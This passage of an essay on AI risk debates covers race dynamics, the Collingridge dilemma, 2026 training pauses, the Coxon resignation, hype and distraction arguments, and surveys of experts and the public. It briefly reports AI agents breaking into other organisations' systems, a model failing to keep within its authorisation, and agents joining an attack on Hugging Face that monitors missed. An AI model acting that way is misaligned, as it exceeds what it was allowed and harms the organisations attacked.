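Competition is the best support for the first step. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies keep going partly because they think somebody else will build advanced AI if they don't (transcript on openparliament.ca). Governments reason similarly. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

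A small example shows when this reasoning holds. Two developers can each race or be careful. If both are careful, each gets 60. If both race, each gets 50, because they waste effort on rivalry. If only one races, it gets 100 and the other gets 20. Each developer that races also adds to the chance of a disaster in which both lose 1,000. If the chance of disaster is *p*, a developer that would otherwise get *v* gets (1 − *p*) × *v* − 1,000 × *p* on average.

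| What they do | Each racer adds 1% to the risk | Each racer adds 5% to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both go carefully | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one races | Racer 89, the other 10 | Racer 45, the other −31 |
| Both race | 29 each | −55 each |

When racing adds 1 per cent, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 29 instead of 60. They would need an enforceable agreement to do better. When racing adds 5 per cent, each does better by going carefully even if the other races, so they need no treaty, only a shared belief that the danger is that large. Grace argues along these lines in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), doubting that even a selfish competitor should want to race.

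Bessent would say that the table understates how bad it is to lose. Suppose being left behind is worth −200 instead of 20, and racing still adds 5 per cent. A careful developer with a racing rival now gets −240 on average, and would get −55 by racing too. If the rival is careful, the developer still does better by being careful, getting 60 instead of 45. Each developer then does best by doing what the other does, so a great deal depends on whether each can check what the other is doing. On these numbers, "We can't pause because they won't" may be a good reason not to pause alone, but it is also a good reason to find out whether they would pause if we did.

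Krueger thinks checking is feasible because the leading companies need enormous numbers of chips and the energy to run them. If nobody could get these, he says, the race could not continue at anything like its present pace. Bengio thinks that with perfect coordination, the world would not strictly need a technical solution to the control problem, because everyone could agree to avoid experiments with a real risk of producing an uncontrolled AGI. But he adds that humanity consists of billions of people with their own interests, which are currently driving the race.

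### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that makes both "too early" and "too late" sound plausible. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and difficult" (quoted in *Silicon Sovereigns*, 2025). By then, firms have built factories, customers depend on the product, and its makers can afford lobbyists.

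*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI for now, expects limits on the computing power developers may use to become harder to maintain. Today such a limit would affect only a handful of companies, but many more organisations will be able to exceed it as chips become cheaper. Better algorithms will also let systems under the limit match the capabilities that once required exceeding it, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. The essay argues that limits are still worth imposing, because a few years of working limits would give researchers more time.

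Collingridge recommended choices that people can cheaply correct when they learn more. For AI, a government could require new data centres to keep records of large training runs and to have a tested way of stopping them. Owners could include this in the design at little cost, whereas adding it to hundreds of finished buildings would be expensive. If the danger turned out to be small, the government could drop the requirement. The dilemma also doesn't rule out acting late. Control usually gets harder and more expensive with time, but countries did eventually remove lead from petrol, long after an industry had grown up around it.

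### When people have held back

Grace lists several technologies that people could build but have slowed or abandoned, including nuclear power, gene drives, geoengineering and human cloning. These examples weaken the case for fatalism about AI.

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying dangerous genes might escape from a laboratory. Scientists observed the pause although no law required it. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) treats this as a model for AI because the scientists stopped only some experiments and recommended that research continue.

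The biologists had a much easier task than AI developers would. Most of them depended on public grants, so a funding agency could enforce the guidelines. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, so a delay meant losing some months of work and perhaps a discovery, but not a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They also knew roughly what would allow them to end the pause, since laboratories already had ways to contain dangerous microbes.

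Scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of people, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. This restraint has lasted nearly thirty years, even among countries that disagree about much else. But few people want a clone, many find the idea repellent, and a country that cloned its citizens would gain no advantage over its rivals, because the clones would be ordinary babies.

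Grace's better example is the genetic modification of human embryos. It might make a country more competitive, yet countries have barely pursued it, even without an explicit agreement between them. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of embryos that were later born, China sent him to prison. However, any reward from this technology would take at least twenty years to arrive, because the children would have to grow up first, while AI companies are already earning tens of billions of dollars a year.

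Arms control is closer to the competition Bessent describes, and its record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. The 1987 treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles did provide for inspections, and the two superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. It collapsed in 2019, but only after lasting three decades between states that distrusted each other. This suggests that rivals can restrain themselves when they can count what the other side has. Inspectors might be able to count data centres in much the same way, though it is harder to check what a data centre is computing than whether a missile has been destroyed.

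### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused or delayed training several times in 2026, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (September 2026).

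OpenAI also dropped its plan for an October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This decision is hard to reconcile with the view that companies will release everything they can build.

But the pauses didn't stop the industry. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. The pauses affected the timing of some systems and the safeguards around them. That is a larger effect than a fatalist would expect, though much smaller than PauseAI wants.

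On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for other companies. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", as the Indian news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

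Anthropic's own policy shows how strong the pressure to race is. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). This need not be hypocritical beside the September essay, because a developer who thinks losing the race would be very bad, as in the changed version of the example above, would want everyone to slow down together without anyone having to do it alone.

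Companies can't arrange that by themselves if rivals in other countries carry on, and the American government has been reluctant to help. In late September, President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*, September 2026). On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. On 4 October, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

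Yet on 25 September, four days before the accord, the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Neither side promised to slow down. But less than three weeks earlier, Bessent had treated China's refusal to pause as a fact, and the two governments could now ask each other about a pause at their regular talks. The incident channel is useful even without a pause, since each country could learn from the other's accidents.

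### What people can still choose about jobs

Fatalism is less convincing about jobs, because governments can still do a lot after AI has learned to do the work. They can influence how fast firms replace people, how workers retrain and who owns the machines, and they can change what they tax.

The pace of automation depends partly on tax. Many countries tax wages more heavily than equipment. Suppose a job costs $40,000 a year if a person does it and $44,000 if software does. With a 25 per cent tax on labour and a 5 per cent tax on software, the person costs the firm $50,000 and the software $46,200. The firm will buy the software even though it costs more before tax. A government could remove this incentive by taxing both at the same rate, without forbidding anything. Firms would still choose AI where it is much cheaper before tax.

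The same subtraction applies to retraining as to AGI. If a payroll clerk's job will last six more years and qualifying for a new occupation takes four, she has to start within two years. She can't know how long her job will last, but a training programme that lets people study while they still earn a wage would cut the cost of starting early.

Governments will also need to attend to tax revenue if labour's share of income falls. In an economy with an income of 100, made up of 60 in wages and 40 in profits, a 30 per cent tax on wages and a 15 per cent tax on profits raise 24. If AI raises income to 120 while wages fall to a fifth of that, or 24, the same taxes raise only 21.6, although the country is richer and more people need support. Raising the tax on profits to 22.5 per cent would bring revenue back to 24 per cent of income. That rate is well within the range countries already charge,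 though companies may try to move their profits abroad.

Early decisions matter most for ownership. In November 1976, seven months before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Alaskans voted to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a public fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The vote was easier to win before anyone relied on the money. Alaska already owned the land above much of the oil, whereas no government owns the leading AI companies. A government that wanted a similar fund would have to buy shares or ask for them in return for something the companies need, such as public land or electricity. The shares will cost more if AI does what its makers expect.

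## "It is hype and a distraction", and what motives can show

AI's makers profit if people believe it will be immensely powerful, so many people hear a warning about its power as a sales pitch. Others say the warnings come from science fiction, or that they draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. These responses are mostly about the people who give the warnings and the effects of listening to them, so they could all be correct without settling whether AI is dangerous.

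### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that two researchers still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Samuel Marks said that employees were generally more worried the more senior they were.

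Coxon and Hubinger were warning about a future system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, not about today's products. Hubinger called the risk from present models low, and Coxon told CNN that these models were not intelligent enough to outsmart humanity, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

Several commentators thought the alarm overblown, but they had different reasons:

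- A writer in the British magazine Prospect complained that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate. The article presents the extinction story as a distraction from disinformation, stolen intellectual property and lost jobs.
- Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned on the news site Semafor that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss real risks, such as economic upheaval.
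- Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, told readers of VentureBeat that he is more afraid of people using AI to hurt one another.
- Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, wrote that the people telling the story have "something to sell".

Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, called anxiety about AI rational but the ten days of debate after the resignation "absurd and irresponsible".

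### "It is science fiction"

Artificial beings have threatened their makers in fiction for two centuries. The Prospect article traces the theme from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity. It argues that these stories prepared audiences to believe whatever AI companies tell them about the power of their machines.

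Fiction may explain why people find the warning easy to imagine, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and Leo Szilard read it the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Most things in novels never happen, so a story isn't evidence of danger either.

Much of what the writer attacks also plays no part in Russell's argument about loss of control. The article spends several paragraphs denying that chatbots are conscious, but none of Russell's four steps mentions consciousness. The article also calls AGI a "grab-bag" of abilities that companies find achievable and useful, and scientifically meaningless as a description of human intelligence. That may be a good criticism of the term, but a machine with only the commercially useful abilities could still threaten a great many jobs.

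The article makes a stronger complaint about whom journalists listen to. The linguist Emily Bender says that journalists believe whatever people in the industry tell them, whether those people praise AI or fear it, but put critics in a "sceptics box". Knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on how governments or labour markets will respond to it. However, Coxon didn't need special expertise to report what his colleagues believed, because he worked with them.

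### "It is marketing"

People who call the warnings marketing usually reason like this:

1. An AI company makes more money if investors and customers think its product is extremely powerful.
2. A warning that the product could kill everyone makes it sound extremely powerful.
3. So people in the industry give the warning in order to make money.
4. So we can ignore it.

The first two steps have some truth, though such a warning could also frighten customers and bring in regulators. The third step doesn't follow, because people can benefit from saying something they sincerely believe.

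We can partly test the third step by looking at people with less to gain. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Academics and others with no AI company to promote also signed that year's statement on extinction. Coxon gave up his job and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. He said his posts were "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private.

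None of this proves the warnings are sincere. Coxon's resignation made him famous, and Messer thinks importance is the real reward. He says most people who call AI dangerous need it to be, because that makes them important. It's hard to imagine what could refute this, since anyone who speaks publicly about an important subject gets some attention. Messer co-founded a technology company, Collective[i], so if having something to sell disqualified a speaker, his article would be disqualified too.

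Supporters of fast AI development have also called Coxon's exit part of an organised plan, according to the Greek outlet Newsit's *Τζέικομπ Κόξον*. He says he made the decision to leave on his own, then asked friends and people who work on AI safety for advice. Those people helped to spread his message. Most successful campaigns involve some planning, so even an organised launch would be weak evidence of whether he believed what he wrote.

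To support his charge, Messer says that people who predicted mass unemployment until about 2023 switched to predicting extinction when the jobs did not disappear. But the dates don't fit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, Yampolskiy was already cataloguing objections to the extinction argument in 2021, and the statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, months before the switch Messer describes. Some public figures did talk about both subjects, but they could have been worried about both.

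Messer's evidence about jobs is better. By his figures, unemployment in the United States was only 4.5 per cent in August 2026. In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Messer points out that Anthropic sells AI. This is a good reason to take the finding seriously, since an employee who wanted to make AI sound powerful would have preferred the opposite result. But it weakens his claim that the people who warn about AI are just selling a story. The finding also covers only the effects so far, and an average for all exposed workers can hide the trouble young people have had in finding their first jobs.

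The charge of hype is stronger when a company says its software can replace a team of accountants. The company profits directly if customers believe the claim, and customers can test it by trying the software, which they can't do with a claim about superintelligence.

The fourth step can be wrong even when the first three are true. For example, house fires are a real danger even though shops that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of them.

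### The Distraction Argument

In June 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public debate, quotes them as saying that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert quoted in the Prospect article, fears that governments will write rules for a fantasy and give up the hard work of governing the technology they already have.

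Swoboda and colleagues set this out as the Distraction Argument. It has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

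The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harm. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Claimed effect | What Swoboda and colleagues answer |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply |
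| Executives dominate policy | They are prominent, but tobacco and energy executives were too, and those industries played their dangers down |
| Companies steer debate to the future | There is little evidence of it, and in 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from telling regulators about safety risks |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks |

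They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might do nothing to prevent loss of control.

Swoboda and colleagues are most convincing about causes, because critics seldom show that talk of extinction increased investment or lobbying. They are less convincing about politics, because legislators spent time writing and passing the bill on catastrophic risks, even though the governor vetoed it. Their analysis also dates from January 2025, well before the White House accord on superintelligence and President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", and politicians now pay far more attention to future AI. One of the team works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and that is a reason to check their examples carefully.

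Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes a version of the argument about institutions. It cites American proposals that apply only to models above a certain level of computing power, and a British institute whose mandate centres on extreme risks. Even the EU's AI Act, which addresses present harms, has a section on risks that may come later. These examples show that governments have spent some effort on future risks. Calling that effort a distraction also requires evidence that they would otherwise have done more about fraud or discrimination.

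Governments can neglect present harms for reasons that have little to do with fear of superintelligence. For example, when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses such as hiring and lending, the European Commission mainly cited delays in technical standards.

Franzen arrives at similar priorities because he believes that any AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value us. If it did not, he believes, people could fight back with other AI systems on their side. The first belief overlooks the difference between what a system understands and what it pursues, which Russell uses to answer Brooks. The second is more plausible, but it depends on those other systems being loyal. People can't take their loyalty for granted, because most of the OpenAI agents active on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Franzen is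 surely right that people will misuse AI.

### An experiment on 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present dangers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

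They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

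The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group. A positive number means the first group gave higher ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of these tests would probably look significant by chance. In the table, "significant" therefore means that a result remained significant after they corrected for this.

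| What participants rated | February or May | June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

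Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction theory. It appeared in the May experiment but not in the larger one a month later, so it may well have been due to chance. The February result suggests the opposite, since people who read about existential threats also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in all groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

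This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from caring about bias or job losses, but it can't show what happens after years of such headlines. A more important gap is that it covers only individuals. A person can rate every danger 9 out of 10, but a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

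Experts, at least, do not seem to be focused mainly on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three of 24 kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have put each risk on the lists of about 12.5 per cent of them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. The question covered a short period, however, which favours dangers that people can already see.

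Even if warnings about advanced AI were proven to distract from more pressing problems, that would show only that people had their priorities wrong. A health service might spend too much on a rare cancer and too little on diabetes, but the cancer would be just as deadly. The argument also gives no reason to worry less about jobs, because critics such as Albergotti count economic disruption among the dangers that deserve more attention.

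### "The sceptics are biased"

People who give warnings also question their opponents' motives. Yampolskiy lists several causes of scepticism about AI risk:

- Some sceptics have no training in the subject, and he complains that the public listens to web developers and psychologists.
- Some are experts in AI but not in its safety. He compares them to an expert on cement who has opinions about where to put the emergency exits.
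- Some doubt things for a living, as members of sceptics' organisations do.
- Some have not read the main books and papers, or have met only weak versions of the arguments.
- Some have careers, shares or research funds that depend on nobody restricting AI.

He adds ordinary psychological biases, such as the tendency to think that bad things happen to other people. He also quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

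Nearly everything on this list could also apply to people who warn about AI. Many are not experts either, and some have read only one side. Safety researchers receive grants and salaries because other people think AI is dangerous. They also chose their field, often because they were already worried, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. Yampolskiy's example of the cement expert is a fair reason not to treat all AI researchers as authorities on safety, but safety specialists are not neutral judges of whether the disputed danger exists.

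In *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, Baum (2018) more carefully separates intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a question better, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. His main example is the "tobacco strategy", in which cigarette companies from the 1950s encouraged doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to avoid regulation. Casper and colleagues call this tactic "deny and delay".

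Baum looked for the same thing in the debate about superintelligence and found only hints of it. Some AI researchers had a reason to play down grand predictions, because the British government had cut their field's funding after a critical report in 1973. Company heads such as Schmidt and Zuckerberg had a reason to avoid regulation. But Baum saw no advertising campaigns, and most of the sceptics he read seemed to be arguing honestly. Of 45 projects trying to build AGI, only two dismissed the risks. He thought this might change if AGI became profitable and governments threatened to restrict it.

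Baum feared that companies might deny the danger to protect their profits. In 2026, Messer and others said that people in the industry proclaim the danger for profit. Both could be true of different companies, or of one company with different audiences. But if self-interest can explain both a warning and a denial, we can't tell which is correct from self-interest alone.

### What a motive can show

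A person's motive is a reason to check their claims, but it does not refute their argument. This applies equally to people who warn about advanced AI and people who offer reassurance about it, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a danger is real. You ask an honest expert who gets such questions right four times out of five. If she warns you, your estimate should rise to 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31 per cent. If she reassures you, it should fall to 3 per cent. Now suppose the expert's job or politics might have led her to give you the same answer whatever she believed.

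| Chance that the expert would have said it anyway | Your estimate after a warning | Your estimate after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31% | 3% |
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 90% | 11% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the expert's warning is worthless as evidence, so your estimate stays at 10 per cent. A biased warning never lowers it. Someone who concludes that AI must be safe because AI companies profit from fear is treating a worthless warning as evidence of safety. People make the same mistake if they conclude that AI must be dangerous because an investor says it is safe.

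People who speak against their own interest, as the Anthropic economists did about jobs, are unlikely to say something they don't believe, so their word counts for more. Coxon's claim that his former colleagues are afraid also counts for more because some of them publicly confirmed it while still employed. But this is evidence about what they believe, and they could still be wrong.

Readers can check an argument for themselves, unlike testimony. The proof by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an uncertain robot does well to leave its off switch alone is valid or invalid regardless of who paid for it. But many arguments about AI depend on facts that only a company knows. OpenAI says that its newer monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack a day early, and outsiders mostly have to trust the company. In such cases, the company's motives matter a good deal, and so does access for independent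 investigators.

Looking at more than a person's income helps in judging whether they are honest. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) reviews how researchers decide whether a speaker means to delay climate policy or has a legitimate concern. They usually rely on one of three things: the speaker's material or ideological ties to fossil-fuel interests; actions such as voting against climate laws; or a record of opposing climate policy, such as having once denied climate change. Lamb and Mattila would also consider how many arguments against action the speaker makes, whether their words have an innocent reading, and whether they are a professional communicator.

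These tests were made for climate policy, where researchers know which industry would gain from delay. With AI they often give mixed results. Anthropic sells AI, keeps building more powerful models and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, but it also stopped its cybersecurity tests when it saw signs of trouble and agreed to let outside evaluators in. A critic could call its warnings advertising, while a defender could call them sincere but not strong enough to overcome competition, which is roughly what Marks says about the industry. The tests are more useful for an individual such as Coxon, who had almost no public profile before he resigned to speak. His behaviour suggests that he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong.

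Ideological ties are a poor test of honesty in this debate, because someone who has always distrusted government may sincerely think that AI rules will do harm.

### What AI researchers think

In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people who work on machine learning, nearly all chosen from those who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Their answers are dated, since they came before ChatGPT, but they show what researchers said when presented with the arguments at length.

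About 75 per cent thought that people would eventually build something like AGI, and 22 per cent said it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see a way there from the AI of the time. Opinion was divided on the claim that a highly intelligent system would fail to do exactly what its designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Those who rejected it commonly said that:

- engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work;
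- people would test systems and fix the faults before release;
- nobody would give a system an objective that led to such trouble;
- humans have conflicting goals too, and society copes;
- AI doesn't have to share our goals perfectly.

The interviewees were just as divided on the claim that such a system would have reasons to avoid being switched off. Those who disagreed mostly said that designers would choose objectives that gave it no such reasons, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen of the interviewees were more worried about people misusing AI.

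These are mostly reassurances, and the speakers gave reasons that others can examine. Nothing in the interviews suggests that money explains their doubts, though few people would tell an interviewer that their salary had affected their opinions. When Gates's team contacted the participants five or six months later, 51 per cent said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. People may exaggerate such effects to please their interviewer, but many of these researchers evidently had not made up their minds.

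In Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 111 AI experts rated their agreement with several stock responses. Field wrote the statements after analysing 42 of Gates's interviews. The table shows how many people agreed with each statement and each group's average rating, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
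|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

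If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 per cent (42 + 77 − 100) said both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, or they may think somebody should look into the risks anyway. Agreeing with a stock response therefore doesn't always mean dismissing the whole subject.

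Field found that the experts' answers formed two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that we can switch it off, that it won't have its own goals, and that people exaggerate the risks. They also want AGI sooner. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

Experts who knew less about AI safety also tended to be less worried. Sixty-three per cent of those surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

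That is possible, but the survey supports it only weakly. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15 per cent of them who trusted the off switch were about four people. Some of those 25 were probably professional safety researchers.

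Field also asked participants to read a short text. Some read Russell or another writer who warns about technology, and others read an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. If scepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity, one might expect a good explanation to have some effect, though a few minutes' reading is a much weaker test than a long conversation with Gates.

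The sample is also a problem, because only about 10 per cent of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed took part, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to answer. Safety researchers made up about 9 per cent of the sample, or at most ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme that also funded the survey. The 42 and 35 per cent are therefore rough estimates of how common these responses are. Field cites a far larger survey of thousands of researchers, in which roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent. Researchers evidently disagree, so it is inaccurate to say either that the experts aren't worried or that they agree that AI is dangerous.

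### What the public thinks

The American public does not usually dismiss worries about AI. In June 2026, 52 per cent of adults told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Another 37 per cent felt both equally, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Among adults under 30, 55 per cent were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group had been.

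Pew's question was about daily life, so these people may have been thinking of jobs, privacy or fake videos rather than losing control. Blue Rose Research did ask about survival, in a poll dated the day after Coxon resigned. Of roughly 2,300 people, 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and 80 per cent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Franzen, who reports these figures, notes that the firm is aligned with the Democratic Party and that a technology think tank has accused it of asking leading questions about AI. The poll also came out in a week when the news was full of talk about extinction, so any quick shift in opinion may not last.
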